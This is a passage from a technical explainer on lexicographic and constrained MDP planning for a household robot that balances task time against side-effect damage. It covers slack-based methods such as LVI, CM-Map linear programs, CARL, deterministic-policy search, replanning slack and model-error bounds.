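*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (December 2025) extends LVI to objectives that count only the worst single step of a run. Such an objective suits a householder who may not mind five faint marks on the rug but would mind one deep stain. The paper ranks a worst-step cost first and an ordinary total cost second.

Ordinary value iteration fails on such costs because the best action depends on what has already happened. Before the robot has left any stain, it has a reason to avoid one of 20 points. Once it has left a stain of 30 points, another of 20 doesn't raise the maximum, so that reason is gone. Value iteration works again if the state includes the worst cost so far.

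This creates a second difficulty, which resembles the waiting trap. Once a robot has taken a step with a penalty of 30 points, it can wander indefinitely among steps with penalties of 30 or less without making its score worse. The planner therefore gives the robot a fixed number of steps to reach the goal and imposes a huge penalty if it fails. In the paper's grid-world test, the limit is 200 steps and the penalty for failure is a million. Most steps have a penalty of 20, but the robot has to pass through one of two gateways, with penalties of 30 and 90, and it chose the one with the smaller penalty. In the run shown in the paper, it entered that gateway five times, which the worst-step objective does not discourage.

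The larger state increases the computation needed for planning. With up to 200 steps left and a worst cost so far of 0, 20, 30 or 90, the planner needs about 800 copies of each grid position. It needs more if the task includes rules about the order of events, as in the paper's second test, where the robot had to visit certain cells in sequence without entering a forbidden one.

The paper gives no limit on the total loss from the planner's small per-action tolerances, but one follows from the argument for LVI. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, a tolerance of η per action leads to a total loss of at most η times the number of steps. A task-first planner would rank time first and the worst stain second. To keep the total delay within 5 minutes over 200 steps, it could limit each action's loss to 1.5 seconds.

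## Computing the best policy under one overall slack

LVI can leave most of the slack unused, because its per-action limits reserve time for losses that may never happen. A single limit on the expected time of the whole job instead lets the planner use the slack wherever it prevents the most damage. *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) introduced an exact method of this kind, which Miura and colleagues call CM-Map. CM-Map works through the ranked objectives one at a time.

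1. Minimize the first cost with no limits, and record the lowest expected total from the starting state.
2. Add the slack to that total. The sum becomes a limit on the first cost.
3. Minimize the second cost among the policies that meet the limit. Add the second slack to the result to get a limit on the second cost.
4. Carry on in the same way until the last cost. The policy from the last round is the answer.

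For the box, a slack of 2 minutes gives a limit of 12 minutes in the second round. The planner uses the earlier rounds only to set limits and discards their policies.

### The linear program

Each round is a constrained MDP, which the planner can solve as a *linear program*, a problem in which both the quantity to minimize and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are $x_{s,a}$, the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ during the job. The expected damage is the sum of each count times the damage of that action, and the expected time is the same sum with each action's time in place of its damage. The probabilities in a policy don't work as unknowns, because the chance of reaching a late state is a product of many of them.

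The second round for the box-pushing robot is

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,C_2(s,a)$$

subject to

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{s,a} &\ge 0 && \text{for every state and action}\\
\text{out}(s)-\text{in}(s) &= 0 && \text{for every state except the start and the goals}\\
\text{out}(s_0)-\text{in}(s_0) &= 1 && \text{for the starting state } s_0\\
\textstyle\sum_{g}\text{in}(g) &= 1 && \text{over all goal states } g\\
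\textstyle\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,C_1(s,a) &\le V_1^*+\delta
\end{aligned}
$$

Here out(s) is the expected number of times the robot acts in state s, which is the sum of $x_{s,a}$ over the actions a available in s. In(s) is the expected number of arrivals in s, which is the sum of $x_{s',a}\,T(s',a,s)$ over all states s' and actions a that can lead to s.

*Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2024) explains the constraints as a network of pipes. One unit of water enters at the starting state, flows through the actions and drains out at the goals. The first constraint rules out negative flow. The second makes the flow out of each ordinary state equal the flow into it, so the robot leaves a cell as often as it arrives. The third adds the unit of water at the starting state, because the robot begins there without having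 arrived from anywhere. The fourth requires the whole unit to reach a goal, so the robot finishes with certainty. The last constraint is the time limit from the first round. The first round uses the same program with C₁ in place of C₂ and no time limit.

The slipping wheels from the first section illustrate the flow rules. Suppose the robot starts one cell from the goal and each push fails one time in ten. If it pushes x times on average, out is x and in is 0.1x, since a failed push leaves the robot in the same state. The third constraint gives x − 0.1x = 1, so x is 1/0.9, or about 1.11 pushes, as before.

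Once the program has found the best counts, the probability of taking action a in state s is $x_{s,a}/\text{out}(s)$. This formula divides by zero in states the robot never reaches, so the choice of action there is arbitrary, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes. If someone carries the robot into a room that its plan never visits, the robot needs a new plan, whereas LVI computes a sensible action for every state.

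The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, so a 15-by-15 grid with four moves has 900 unknowns, a small problem for a modern solver. For a discounted model, the planner multiplies in(s) by γ and drops the constraint on the goals.

### What randomizing adds

For the box, the program has three unknowns, one for each route:

$$\min\ 10x_A+7x_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_A+x_B+x_C=1,\quad 10x_A+12x_B+15x_C\le 12$$

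The solution is $x_A$ = 0.6, $x_B$ = 0 and $x_C$ = 0.4. The robot takes route C four times in ten and route A otherwise. This is the mixture from the section on slack, and its average damage is 6, compared with 7 for route B.

Miura and colleagues use a smaller example to prove that a method that only returns deterministic policies, as LVI does, can't be optimal in general. Two paths lead from the start to the goal. The upper path has a first cost of 0 and a second cost of 1, and the lower path has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3 on the first cost, the best policy takes the lower path with probability 0.3, which reduces the expected second cost to 0.7. The only deterministic policy within the slack always takes the upper path, so its second cost is 1.

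The robot needs very little randomness to get this benefit. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more unknowns above zero than constraints. There is one flow constraint for each state the robot visits, and the robot needs at least one action in each of those states, so each extra limit allows at most one additional action. With a single time limit, the robot has to randomize in at most one state. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, prove a similar result for problems in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses which of several random processes to advance. With W constraints, an optimal policy picks randomly among W + 1 deterministic rules at the start and then follows the chosen rule.

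The exact method also finds the best policy for the four identical rooms, which LVI could not do. Time and damage are discounted there, and the user allows a loss of 5 minutes. The exact method sends the robot round the first rug and straight over the other three, which uses the full 5 minutes and leaves a discounted damage of 27.1. LVI with its guaranteed setting crossed all four rugs, for a damage of 37.1. No policy can get below 27.1 within the limit, because each discounted minute of detour removes at most two points of damage in any room.

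With three costs, randomizing also changes the limits that the planner passes to later rounds. In the battery example from the section on slack, let the slack be 2 minutes on time and 3 points on damage. In the second round, a planner restricted to fixed routes finds a least damage of 7 and sets the limit at 10. The linear program finds a least damage of 6 by mixing routes A and C, and sets the limit at 9. Both planners then take route B in the third round, because it uses only 4% of the charge and its 7 points of damage are within both limits.

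### Whether the robot is sure to finish

Miura and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists and finishes the job if some policy finishes it with certainty and every policy that might never finish has an infinite expected task cost. These two conditions rule out the case where a planner that ranks damage second never delivers the box because that does the least damage.

The proof follows the rounds of the algorithm. With one cost, the problem is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, for which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved the result in 1991. For each later cost, the best policy from the previous round meets every limit, including the new one, because a slack is never negative, so the linear program has at least one policy to choose from. Its minimum is also bounded from below, so an optimal policy exists. That policy meets the limit on task cost, which is finite, so by the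 second condition it must finish. A designer who fixes the limits in advance, as in a constrained MDP, has no such guarantee, because the limits may be impossible to meet.

Only the task cost has to be infinite for a policy that never finishes. This is convenient because most actions do no damage, so the robot could drive in circles on bare floor forever with zero damage. Its task cost would still be infinite, because the task is measured in minutes. If the designer measured the task in pushes instead, standing still forever would have a task cost of zero, and the second condition would fail.

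Discounting breaks the condition too, because with γ at 0.95 waiting forever takes only 20 discounted minutes. With each route split into one-minute steps, route A takes about 8 discounted minutes. If route C is closed and the user sets a slack of 13, the limit is about 21. Waiting forever meets that limit and does no damage, so the exact planner leaves the box where it is. Without discounting, waiting forever takes infinitely long, so the planner sends the robot along route B. Saisubramanian and colleagues use this discount factor in their experiments, so anyone who combines their model with the exact method should not discount the minutes.

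Under the theorem, a robot can still take longer than necessary on the clean route through the garden if the slack allows it. The designer can add one more linear program that minimizes time while holding damage at its minimum, which has the same effect as the tie-break that Saisubramanian and colleagues use.

### Searching only the states that matter

A linear program over every state becomes too large in big models, and most of the computation is unnecessary. For example, a robot pushing a box across the living room doesn't need a plan for the attic.

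Miura and colleagues therefore solve each round with I-dual, a *heuristic search* algorithm that Trevizan and colleagues published in 2016. It begins with a model that contains only the starting state and the states one action away. Those outer states, called the fringe, serve as temporary goals. Each has estimates of the further damage and time before the real goal is reached, and these must never be too high. An estimate of zero is always safe for damage, and the number of cells to the goal works for time if each move takes a minute. The algorithm solves the linear program for this small model, adds the actions and successors of any fringe states that receive flow, and solves again. When no flow ends at the fringe, the policy is optimal for the full problem, because a state outside the plan can't be better than its estimate. The attic never enters the model if even the optimistic estimate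 for going there exceeds the time limit.

Miura and colleagues save time by reusing estimates from the first round, which is possible because all rounds share the same states. The first round has no limits, so a standard search algorithm can solve it faster than I-dual can. They tried LAO* and LRTDP. LRTDP runs simulated journeys from the start and updates the states it visits. While the search improves its estimates of time, it also updates the estimates for the other costs. I-dual then uses these estimates in the later rounds. They are still safe, because adding a limit can only raise the lowest achievable cost.

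The algorithms were tested on the car-racing problem, in which the state is the car's position and velocity and there are nine ways to change the velocity at each step. The table gives the planning time and the number of states generated on three tracks, with a slack of 0.1 on both time and velocity changes.

| Track | Linear program over all states | I-dual | LAO*, then I-dual |
|---|---|---|---|
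| Blank | 361.8 s (74,636) | 22.6 s (3,766) | 26.4 s (1,952) |
| Symmetric | 57.9 s (61,862) | 378.7 s (9,184) | 45.2 s (3,161) |
| Third track | 54.2 s (14,270) | 160.0 s (8,268) | 53.0 s (7,039) |

On the blank track, search generated about a twentieth of the states and was 16 times faster than the full program. On the symmetric track, I-dual generated about a seventh of the states but took more than six times as long as the full program, because its estimates gave little guidance and it had to solve a new linear program after every expansion. The shortcut removed most of that extra time. On the third track, every search had to generate about half the states or more, so the saving was small. The result there also depended on the slack. At a slack of 5, the full program took 159.3 seconds and the search with LAO* took 17.7.

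Search has a much clearer advantage in the simulated rescue. The model must track every cell where a survivor might be, so the number of states grows very quickly. On 5-by-5 grids with half the cells uncertain, the full model had about 89 million states, and the linear program solved none of the 30 test problems within the limits of an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. The searches solved between 17 and 28 of the 30, depending on the setting. In the easiest setting, the version that starts with LRTDP generated about 3,300 states on average and took 135 seconds. Search also cut the time to plan a hybrid car's route and engine use between two towns from 195 seconds to between 67 and 83.

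### How much better the exact policies are

LVI can do arbitrarily worse than the exact method, but the gap in these experiments was smaller than that worst case suggests. On the blank track, LVI failed to give up any time to improve the other two costs, yet its values for those costs were not very different from the best ones. The two methods had similar values on the other tracks. In the rescue, both methods reached the lowest possible fuel use once the slack was large enough.

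Miura and colleagues gave LVI a per-action slack equal to the exact method's overall slack, and they point out that the overall slack is the stricter limit. LVI could lose that much time at every step, so its good scores did not come with the same guarantee on the task. The safe setting from the previous section would have given it far less freedom. The exact method is therefore worth the extra computation mainly when the user needs the limit on the task to hold and wants to use all of the slack.

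### A faster way to solve each round

*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) replaces the linear programs with a series of ordinary planning problems. Its algorithm, CARL, adds a penalty for each unit of a limited cost and adjusts the penalty until the limit holds.

For the box with a limit of 12 minutes, let λ be the price of a minute in points of damage. Each route's score is its damage plus λ times the minutes by which it exceeds the limit, or minus λ times the minutes it has to spare:

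$$A:\ 10-2\lambda \qquad B:\ 7 \qquad C:\ 3\lambda$$

At λ = 0, route C has the lowest score but takes 3 minutes too long, so λ must rise. At λ = 4, route A has the lowest score and takes 2 minutes less than the limit, so λ must fall. A and C have equal scores when 10 − 2λ = 3λ, which gives λ = 2. At this value both score 6 and B scores 7. CARL keeps the tied routes and finds the mixture that takes exactly 12 minutes on average, which is again A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. The tied score of 6 is the least expected damage possible within the limit.

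The multiplier of 2 also means that one more minute of slack would reduce the damage by 2, as in the table in the section on slack. The user gets this figure without solving the problem for a range of slack values, but it holds only while the best mixture combines the same policies.

For each penalty weight, the algorithm solves an ordinary MDP with one cost, for which very fast search methods exist. It solved an average of 6.7 such MDPs to find each solution. With one core and 30 minutes for each problem, CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 test problems, while the older search methods based on linear programs solved 808. In one of the harder rescue settings, on a 5-by-5 grid, it solved all 30 problems in a little over two minutes each, while I-dual solved 6. It is best suited to problems with a single limit, such as task-first planning with two objectives, because one weight is easy to adjust.

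CARL did worse than the strongest older method on some problems with very tight limits, because its search estimates ignore the limits. In simulated printing jobs with little tolerance for failed components, the older method was several times faster. A task-first planner's time limit is tight whenever the slack is small, so CARL's advantage on the box might shrink at a slack of a few seconds. The tests used fixed limits, so they measure the speed of a single round, not the whole sequence.

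### When the policy has to be deterministic

In the box example, the randomized policy either takes 10 minutes and dirties the rug, or takes 15 minutes and exceeds the limit by 3. A householder waiting for one delivery might reasonably prefer route B, which takes 12 minutes every time. Schmalz and Trevizan's 2024 paper has a sharper example, with three ways to make a journey.

| Way to travel | Money | Fuel | Time |
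|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The aim is to spend the least money while using at most 5 units of fuel and 5 of time on average. The best randomized policy goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4, at an average cost of 2.6, but every journey breaks one of the limits. The medium option costs 7 and always stays within both.

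Schmalz and Trevizan list other reasons to rule out random choices. Several agents are hard to coordinate when each acts at random, a random choice of treatment can be unethical, aviation rules may forbid it, and a person may have to explain or answer for the decision afterwards. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) restricts its planner for aircraft operations to deterministic policies for similar reasons. A robot that moves boxes all day can avoid randomness more simply. It can take route C on four of every ten deliveries, on a fixed schedule, and get the same averages.

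The restriction makes planning much harder. Miura and colleagues report that finding the best deterministic policy is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Pineda and colleagues derived this from a result that Feinberg published in 2000 for constrained MDPs. A row of rooms shows where the difficulty comes from. Going round the rug in the first room takes 3 minutes and saves 9 points of damage, and going round the rug in the second takes 4 minutes and saves 10. The user allows 5 minutes for detours, without discounting. A randomized policy can go round the first rug every time and the second half the time, which saves 14 points on average. It takes the detours in order of points saved per minute, and takes the last one only as often as the remaining time allows.

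The slack allows a deterministic policy only one detour. The best choice is the second rug, which saves 10 points, although the first saves more per minute. With thirty rooms there are over a billion combinations of detours, and choosing detours by points saved per minute no longer guarantees the best combination. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

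Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with one limit, and with two limits even finding a deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard, as *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports. With three ranked costs, if the earlier rounds set their limits using randomized policies, a deterministic policy that meets all the limits may not exist. For example, with a slack of 2 minutes on time and none on damage, the linear program sets the damage limit at 6, but no single route takes at most 12 minutes and does at most 6 points of damage. The designer therefore has to require a deterministic policy in every round, so that the next round has at least one that meets the limits.

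One way to enforce the rule is to add a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, with at most one yes per state. An action's count can be above zero only if its variable is yes, which the program expresses as

$$x_{s,a}\le M\,\Delta_{s,a}$$

The variable $\Delta_{s,a}$ is 1 if the policy uses action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and M is a constant at least as large as any count the best policy needs. Dolgov and Durfee devised this program for discounted models. Schmalz and Trevizan show that M is hard to choose without discounting, because the robot can repeat a loop any number of times. If M is too small, it can rule out the best policy, and if it is far too large, the solver can return a policy that still randomizes. In a task-first problem, the time limit provides a bound for M after the first round. If every action takes at least a minute and the whole job may take 12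 minutes on average, no count can exceed 12, so M can be set to 12.

Schmalz and Trevizan report that the plain version of this program solved none of 120 rescue problems within half an hour each. The better version of their own algorithm, which combines the yes-or-no variables with heuristic search, solved 26. The method of Hong and Williams solved 109. It finds the best price, as CARL does, and then goes through the deterministic policies in order of their score at that price, lowest first. For the box, the price is 2, and routes A and C come first with a score of 6. A meets the time limit with a damage of 10, and C breaks it. B is next, with a score of 7, and it meets the limit with a damage of 7. Every later route scores at least 7, and a route that meets the limit does at least as much damage as its score, so the search stops with B.

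Rescue problems have one limit, and adding more can make the search through policies impractical. In a driving problem with four separate budgets for spare tyres, Hong and Williams's method solved none of 30 instances, while the better version of Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm solved all of them. Designers who don't need the very best policy can use the algorithm in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024), which finds near-optimal deterministic policies in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

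## What the guarantee on the task covers

A task-first planner limits how much worse the agent may do its job. In a comparison of eight approaches to side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues list their own as the only one with such a guarantee. For the policy π that the planner returns, it is

$$\hat V_1(\pi, s) \le \hat V_1^*(s) + \delta$$

Both task values are for a robot starting in state s. The hats mark values computed with the robot's model, which may differ from the real values.

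LVI with its safe per-action slack guarantees this for every state s, while the exact method guarantees it only for the starting state. Both limits apply to averages over many runs and cover only what the designer included in the task cost. If that cost is time in minutes, a policy can scuff the box on every doorframe and still meet the limit if it is quick enough.

### What an average allows

With a slack of 2 minutes, the exact method mixes routes A and C so that deliveries average 12 minutes. The robot dirties the rug in 60% of runs. It takes longer than 12 minutes in 40% of runs, so the limit applies to the average and is not a deadline for each delivery.

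A limit on the average delay can allow much longer delays in rare cases. Suppose the floor is clear on 49 trips out of 50, and on the other a rug lies across it. The only way round the rug takes an extra 200 minutes. Going round adds 4 minutes to the average, so with a slack of 5 minutes the exact planner sends the robot on the detour. LVI would rule out the detour, because it limits the loss from each action, however rarely the robot faces the choice.

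Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, give the example of a person who wants to limit how often they expect to be broke before retirement and who has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. The best policy under the limit is to squander the winnings, because winning is so unlikely that whatever happens afterwards barely affects the average.

The problem also arises when the event is common. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe a rover that can take one of two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher reward but a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 points of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected damage is 5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A is 8, and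 if it reports none, the expected damage is 2. These average 5, which meets the limit, so the best policy enters tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. In half of all runs, the rover therefore enters tunnel A with an expected damage of 8, which exceeds the limit, even though it could take tunnel B. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and point out that restricting the rover to deterministic policies does not prevent it.

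They fix this by applying the limit again at every later point in the run, so that the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost must stay within it. The rover then turns to tunnel B when the sensor reports rocks. For the box with a slack of 2, route C breaks the 12-minute limit as soon as the robot takes it, so the planner returns route B.

A limit on every run would be even stricter, and often impossible to meet. If the wheels slip on one push in ten, any number of slips can happen in a row, so no policy can keep every run under a fixed time. Chong and colleagues advise limiting only the consequences of the agent's own decisions.

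### A wrong penalty can waste the slack but not exceed it

The guarantee doesn't depend on the side-effect penalty, because the planner calculates the time limit from the task cost alone. The table shows how a wrong penalty affects the three routes when the slack is 5 minutes. Each list gives the damage for A, B and C in that order.

| Situation | Learned penalty | Actual damage | Route taken | Minutes | Damage done |
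|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty is correct | 10, 7, 0 | 10, 7, 0 | C | 15 | 0 |
| A false report that C scratches the tiles | 10, 7, 40 | 10, 7, 0 | B | 12 | 7 |
| A painted pattern that the robot takes for a rug | 10, 7, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | C | 15 | 0 |
| Soft parquet on C that nobody reported | 10, 7, 0 | 10, 7, 30 | C | 15 | 30 |

The robot never takes more than 15 minutes, but the extra time may bring no benefit. It spends 5 extra minutes avoiding a painted pattern. On the parquet, it takes 5 minutes longer and does three times the damage of the fastest route, which a robot with no slack would have taken.

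So the planner guarantees nothing comparable about damage. The most anyone can prove is that if the learned penalty misjudges the expected damage of every policy by at most e points, the chosen policy does at most 2e more damage than the least damaging policy within the slack. This is because the penalty can underestimate the chosen policy's damage by e and overestimate the other's by e. In the parquet case e is 30, so the bound allows 60 points more damage than route B's 7, which is too loose to be reassuring.

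If the designer estimates the slack from the learned penalty, an error can also make the slack too large, which is another reason for the user to cap it.

### Replanning can spend the slack more than once

Robots replan often, for example when somebody moves a chair. In the earlier example of four rooms in a row, without discounting, the fastest trip takes 40 minutes. An overall slack of 5 minutes allows 45, which is enough to go round one rug.

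Suppose the robot goes round the rug in the first room and then replans at the second door with a new slack of 5 minutes. The fastest way through the remaining rooms takes 30 minutes, so the new limit is 35, and the robot can go round the second rug too. If this happens at every door, the trip takes 60 minutes. Each plan was within 5 minutes of the optimum from where it started, but the whole trip took 20 minutes longer than the fastest one.

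A strict lexicographic order avoids this because it has no allowance to renew. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* finds that optimal policies for lexicographic objectives keep many of the desirable properties of single-reward policies, while optimal policies for constrained MDPs do not. Adding a slack turns the planner's second round into a constrained MDP. Chong and colleagues show that the original policy stays optimal for the rest of the job if the planner adjusts the limit to the part that remains at that point, which they call the "residual slackness".

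The simplest way to carry the slack forward is to subtract the time already spent from the original limit. After 15 minutes in the first room, 30 remain, so the robot has to cross the other three rugs. Ho and colleagues use a discounted form of this rule. When luck is involved, the limit can become impossible to meet. If the robot goes straight across the first rug but takes 16 minutes because its wheels slip, only 29 remain for three rooms that need at least 30, so no policy can meet the limit.

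*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with learning from recorded data under a cost limit, gives a rule that charges the agent only for its choices. In terms of slack, it is

$$\delta_{next} = \frac{\delta - \left[Q_1(s,a) - V_1(s)\right]}{\gamma}$$

The term in brackets is the loss of the chosen action, which is the quantity that LVI limits. Dividing by γ converts the remaining slack to minutes counted from the next step. Going round the first rug loses 5 minutes, which uses up the slack. Going straight across loses nothing, so the robot keeps its 5 minutes of slack even if the wheels slip, and the limit for the other rooms is the fastest time plus 5 minutes. A single unlucky trip can then take more than 45 minutes, but the paper proves that the average stays within the original limit.

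The same rule prevents the 200-minute detour, because the robot has only 5 minutes of slack left when it finds the rare rug in its way. The rule also suits jobs with several choices better than LVI's even division of the slack, since the robot may spend all 5 minutes in one room. However, the planning problem is larger, because the best action now depends on the remaining slack as well as the state.

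If someone shuts a door and the fastest route becomes 10 minutes longer, the formula keeps the slack the same but measures it from the new fastest time. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' scheme, where a person rearranges the room, the robot's policy in the new layout must instead stay within the slack of the best policy in the *original* layout. That makes sense when the rearrangement is itself a way to reduce damage, because any time it adds delays the user just as a slower, more careful route would.

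### Errors in the task model

The guarantee compares two values that the planner calculated, so it weakens if the task model is wrong. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value can shift. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it for rewards, and for costs it reads

$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T\,V_{max}}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad V_{max} = \frac{C_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

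ε_C is the largest error in the cost of a step, and C_max is the largest possible cost of a step. ε_T is the largest error in the transition probabilities of any action, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the modelled and real probabilities.

Suppose γ is 0.95, every step takes a minute, and a push fails 10% of the time in the model but 11% of the time in reality. The chances of failure and success are each off by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. V_max is 20 minutes, and the bound is 3.8 minutes. An error of 3 seconds in the length of each step would add a minute to the bound.

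Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard bound counts some errors more than once. If the real failure rate is 20%, it gives 38 minutes, although no policy can cost more than 20. For step costs between 0 and 1, their replacement is

$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

This gives 3.2 minutes for the error of one percentage point and 13.1 for the error of ten. They prove that nobody can tighten this limit without further assumptions. A robot stuck behind a locked door reaches it exactly. If the model gives a 1% chance each minute that somebody opens the door, but nobody ever comes, the expected cost is 16.8 discounted minutes and the real cost is 20. Without discounting, the model predicts a wait of 100 minutes, while the real wait never ends.

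Both values in the guarantee can be off by up to e, which now stands for the limit on the error in task value, so the real loss can be as much as δ + 2e. With a slack δ of 5 minutes and an e of 3.2 minutes, the loss can reach 11.4 minutes, more than twice what the user agreed to.

Most model errors do far less harm than the bound allows. If route A is nine pushes long, a failure rate of 11% instead of 10% raises its expected time from 10 minutes to 10.1. The bound is much larger because it covers errors in the worst possible place. A designer should therefore look first for states where a small probability decides whether the robot gets out at all. The slack makes this more important because it lets the robot take detours that the designer may never have timed.

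### When the job might fail

The theorem of Miura and colleagues assumes that the robot has some policy that is certain to complete the job. If every route passes a stairwell down which the box might fall, no such policy exists. Every route then has some chance of never finishing, so its expected time is infinite, which makes expected time a poor measure of the task.

The designer can instead give first priority to the probability of completing the job and second priority to the expected time. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) do this in two stages in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*.

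1. For every state, compute the highest probability p(s) of ever reaching the goal. Delete the actions that lower it, and delete the states from which the goal is out of reach.
2. Multiply each remaining transition probability T(s, a, s′) by p(s′)/p(s), and find the policy with the fewest expected steps in the new model.

The multiplication turns the model into one that describes only successful runs. If a push is equally likely to lead to a cell where success is certain or to one where its probability is 0.6, then p(s) is 0.8. The new probabilities of reaching those cells are 0.625 and 0.375, because successful runs pass through the safer cell more often. The method returns a policy with the highest possible chance of success and, among such policies, the lowest expected number of steps in successful runs.

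The second stage is essential. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested the method on a robot that slides around a frozen lake full of holes. They compared it with Storm, a program that finds a policy with the highest chance of reaching the goal but ignores how long it takes. On one map, Storm's policy took 345 steps on average and theirs took 34, with the same chance of success. Storm's robot circled in an area without holes until it happened to slide out. Storm's policy took at least ten times as many steps as theirs on 69 of 100 random maps, and at least a thousand times as many on 23.

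This method allows no slack in the probability of success, so it chooses a route with a slightly higher chance of success even if that route takes all day. To avoid this, a designer can accept a small loss in the probability. Side effects can be the third objective, after the probability of success and the time taken. In the new model, some policy finishes with certainty and every step takes time, so the exact planner from the previous section can run on it with a slack in minutes. But the new model leaves out failed runs, and these may do the worst damage, for example when a box falls down the stairs. The designer has to count that damage separately, in the original model.

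### Checking a finished policy

An evaluator should start by computing the task value of the final policy and comparing it with the optimum for the same model. Solving the equations for a fixed policy gives this value exactly, along with the loss from every state the robot might reach, so a state with a loss of 200 minutes is visible however rare it is. Simulation is less reliable. A sample of 100 runs has a 13% chance of missing an event that happens on one trip in 50. For the mixture of A and C, the average of 100 runs can easily be half a minute above or below the true 12 minutes, so a result of 12.4 does not show that the policy broke the limit.

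The evaluator should use simulation to measure how much completion times vary, and report the mean, the slowest runs, and the shares of runs that miss the deadline or never finish. If the robot will replan during the job, the simulation has to replan too, because in the four-rooms example each plan passes on its own but the whole trip fails. Trials on the real floor should include the fastest policy as well as the final one, since the user cares about the difference between them in practice.

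Damage has to be measured separately from the learned penalty, because the robot's own records would show a clean run on the soft parquet even if it had damaged the floor. This means inspecting the floor after running both the final policy and the fastest one, whether or not the run succeeded.

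## Slack compared with a cap on side effects and with a weighted penalty

A designer can make an agent balance its task against the damage it does by limiting the delay, by limiting the damage and letting the agent finish as quickly as that limit allows, or by minimizing a weighted sum of delay and damage. The user has to set a different number for each method, and the methods behave differently when the room, the rug or the learned penalty changes.

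### Limiting the damage instead of the delay

A *constrained MDP*, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman, optimizes one expected total while keeping others within fixed limits. The exact task-first planner already solves one in its second round, where it minimizes damage under a limit on time. Work on safety usually swaps the two and minimizes the task cost under a limit on damage:

$$\min_{\pi}\; V_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_2(\pi) \le d$$

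The user chooses the cap, d, in advance. For example, *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) trains agents under caps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ethical violations per run.

With a cap of 6 points, the box-pushing robot takes route A with probability 0.6 and route C with probability 0.4. Its average damage is 6 points and its average time is 12 minutes. A slack of 2 minutes gives the same policy. More generally, a cap of d points gives an average time of 15 − d/2 minutes, and a slack of δ minutes gives an average damage of 10 − 2δ points. Both formulas describe the same line relating average time to average damage, so every slack from 0 to 5 minutes has a matching cap.

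The match no longer holds if the robot has to use one fixed route. A slack of 2 minutes gives route B, but a cap of 6 rules B out and gives C. To get B, the user has to set the cap to at least 7 but below 10.

Wray and colleagues acknowledge that constrained MDPs are potentially the more general model, but they defend lexicographic MDPs as a good compromise between what a designer can express and how much computation the planner needs. That defence applies to LVI but not to the exact method, which has to solve a constrained MDP for every objective after the first.

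Both methods limit averages. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites Altman's result that the best policy under such limits needs no memory of the run so far. Limiting something else, such as the chance that a run does more than 8 points of damage, may require a planner that includes the damage so far in the state.

### What the user has to know

Setting a slack requires some idea of how much delay is acceptable, while setting a cap requires knowing what a point of damage means, which is difficult when the robot has learned the scale from feedback. Under strict approval, the robot records 10 points for every action that the person rejects. A cap of 6 then lets the robot take a rejected route on six deliveries out of ten, however bad or trivial the damage.

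A cap also makes the user depend on the penalty being right. Suppose a lenient judge rejects only route A, so the learned penalties are 10, 0 and 0. Under a cap of 6, the planner takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, for an average of 10.8 minutes. It predicts 6 points of damage, but the real figure is 8.8 because the learned penalties leave out the 7 points that B does. A false report that route C scratches the tiles, scored at 40 points, is worse. Route B then has the lowest penalty, 7 points, so no policy meets the cap and the planner returns nothing. With a slack of 5 minutes, the same report makes the robot take B.

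Both methods can also use their allowance for little benefit. The slack planner may take an extra half hour to avoid damaging the fringe of a rug. A capped planner with fixed routes may do damage to save a few seconds. If a new route takes ten seconds less than C and does 5 points of damage, a robot with a cap of 5 takes it, because damage up to the cap isn't penalized. With a cap of zero, the planner picks the fastest route that does no damage without needing a tie-break, so the robot never spends 40 minutes going through the garden when C is available.

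### When the room changes

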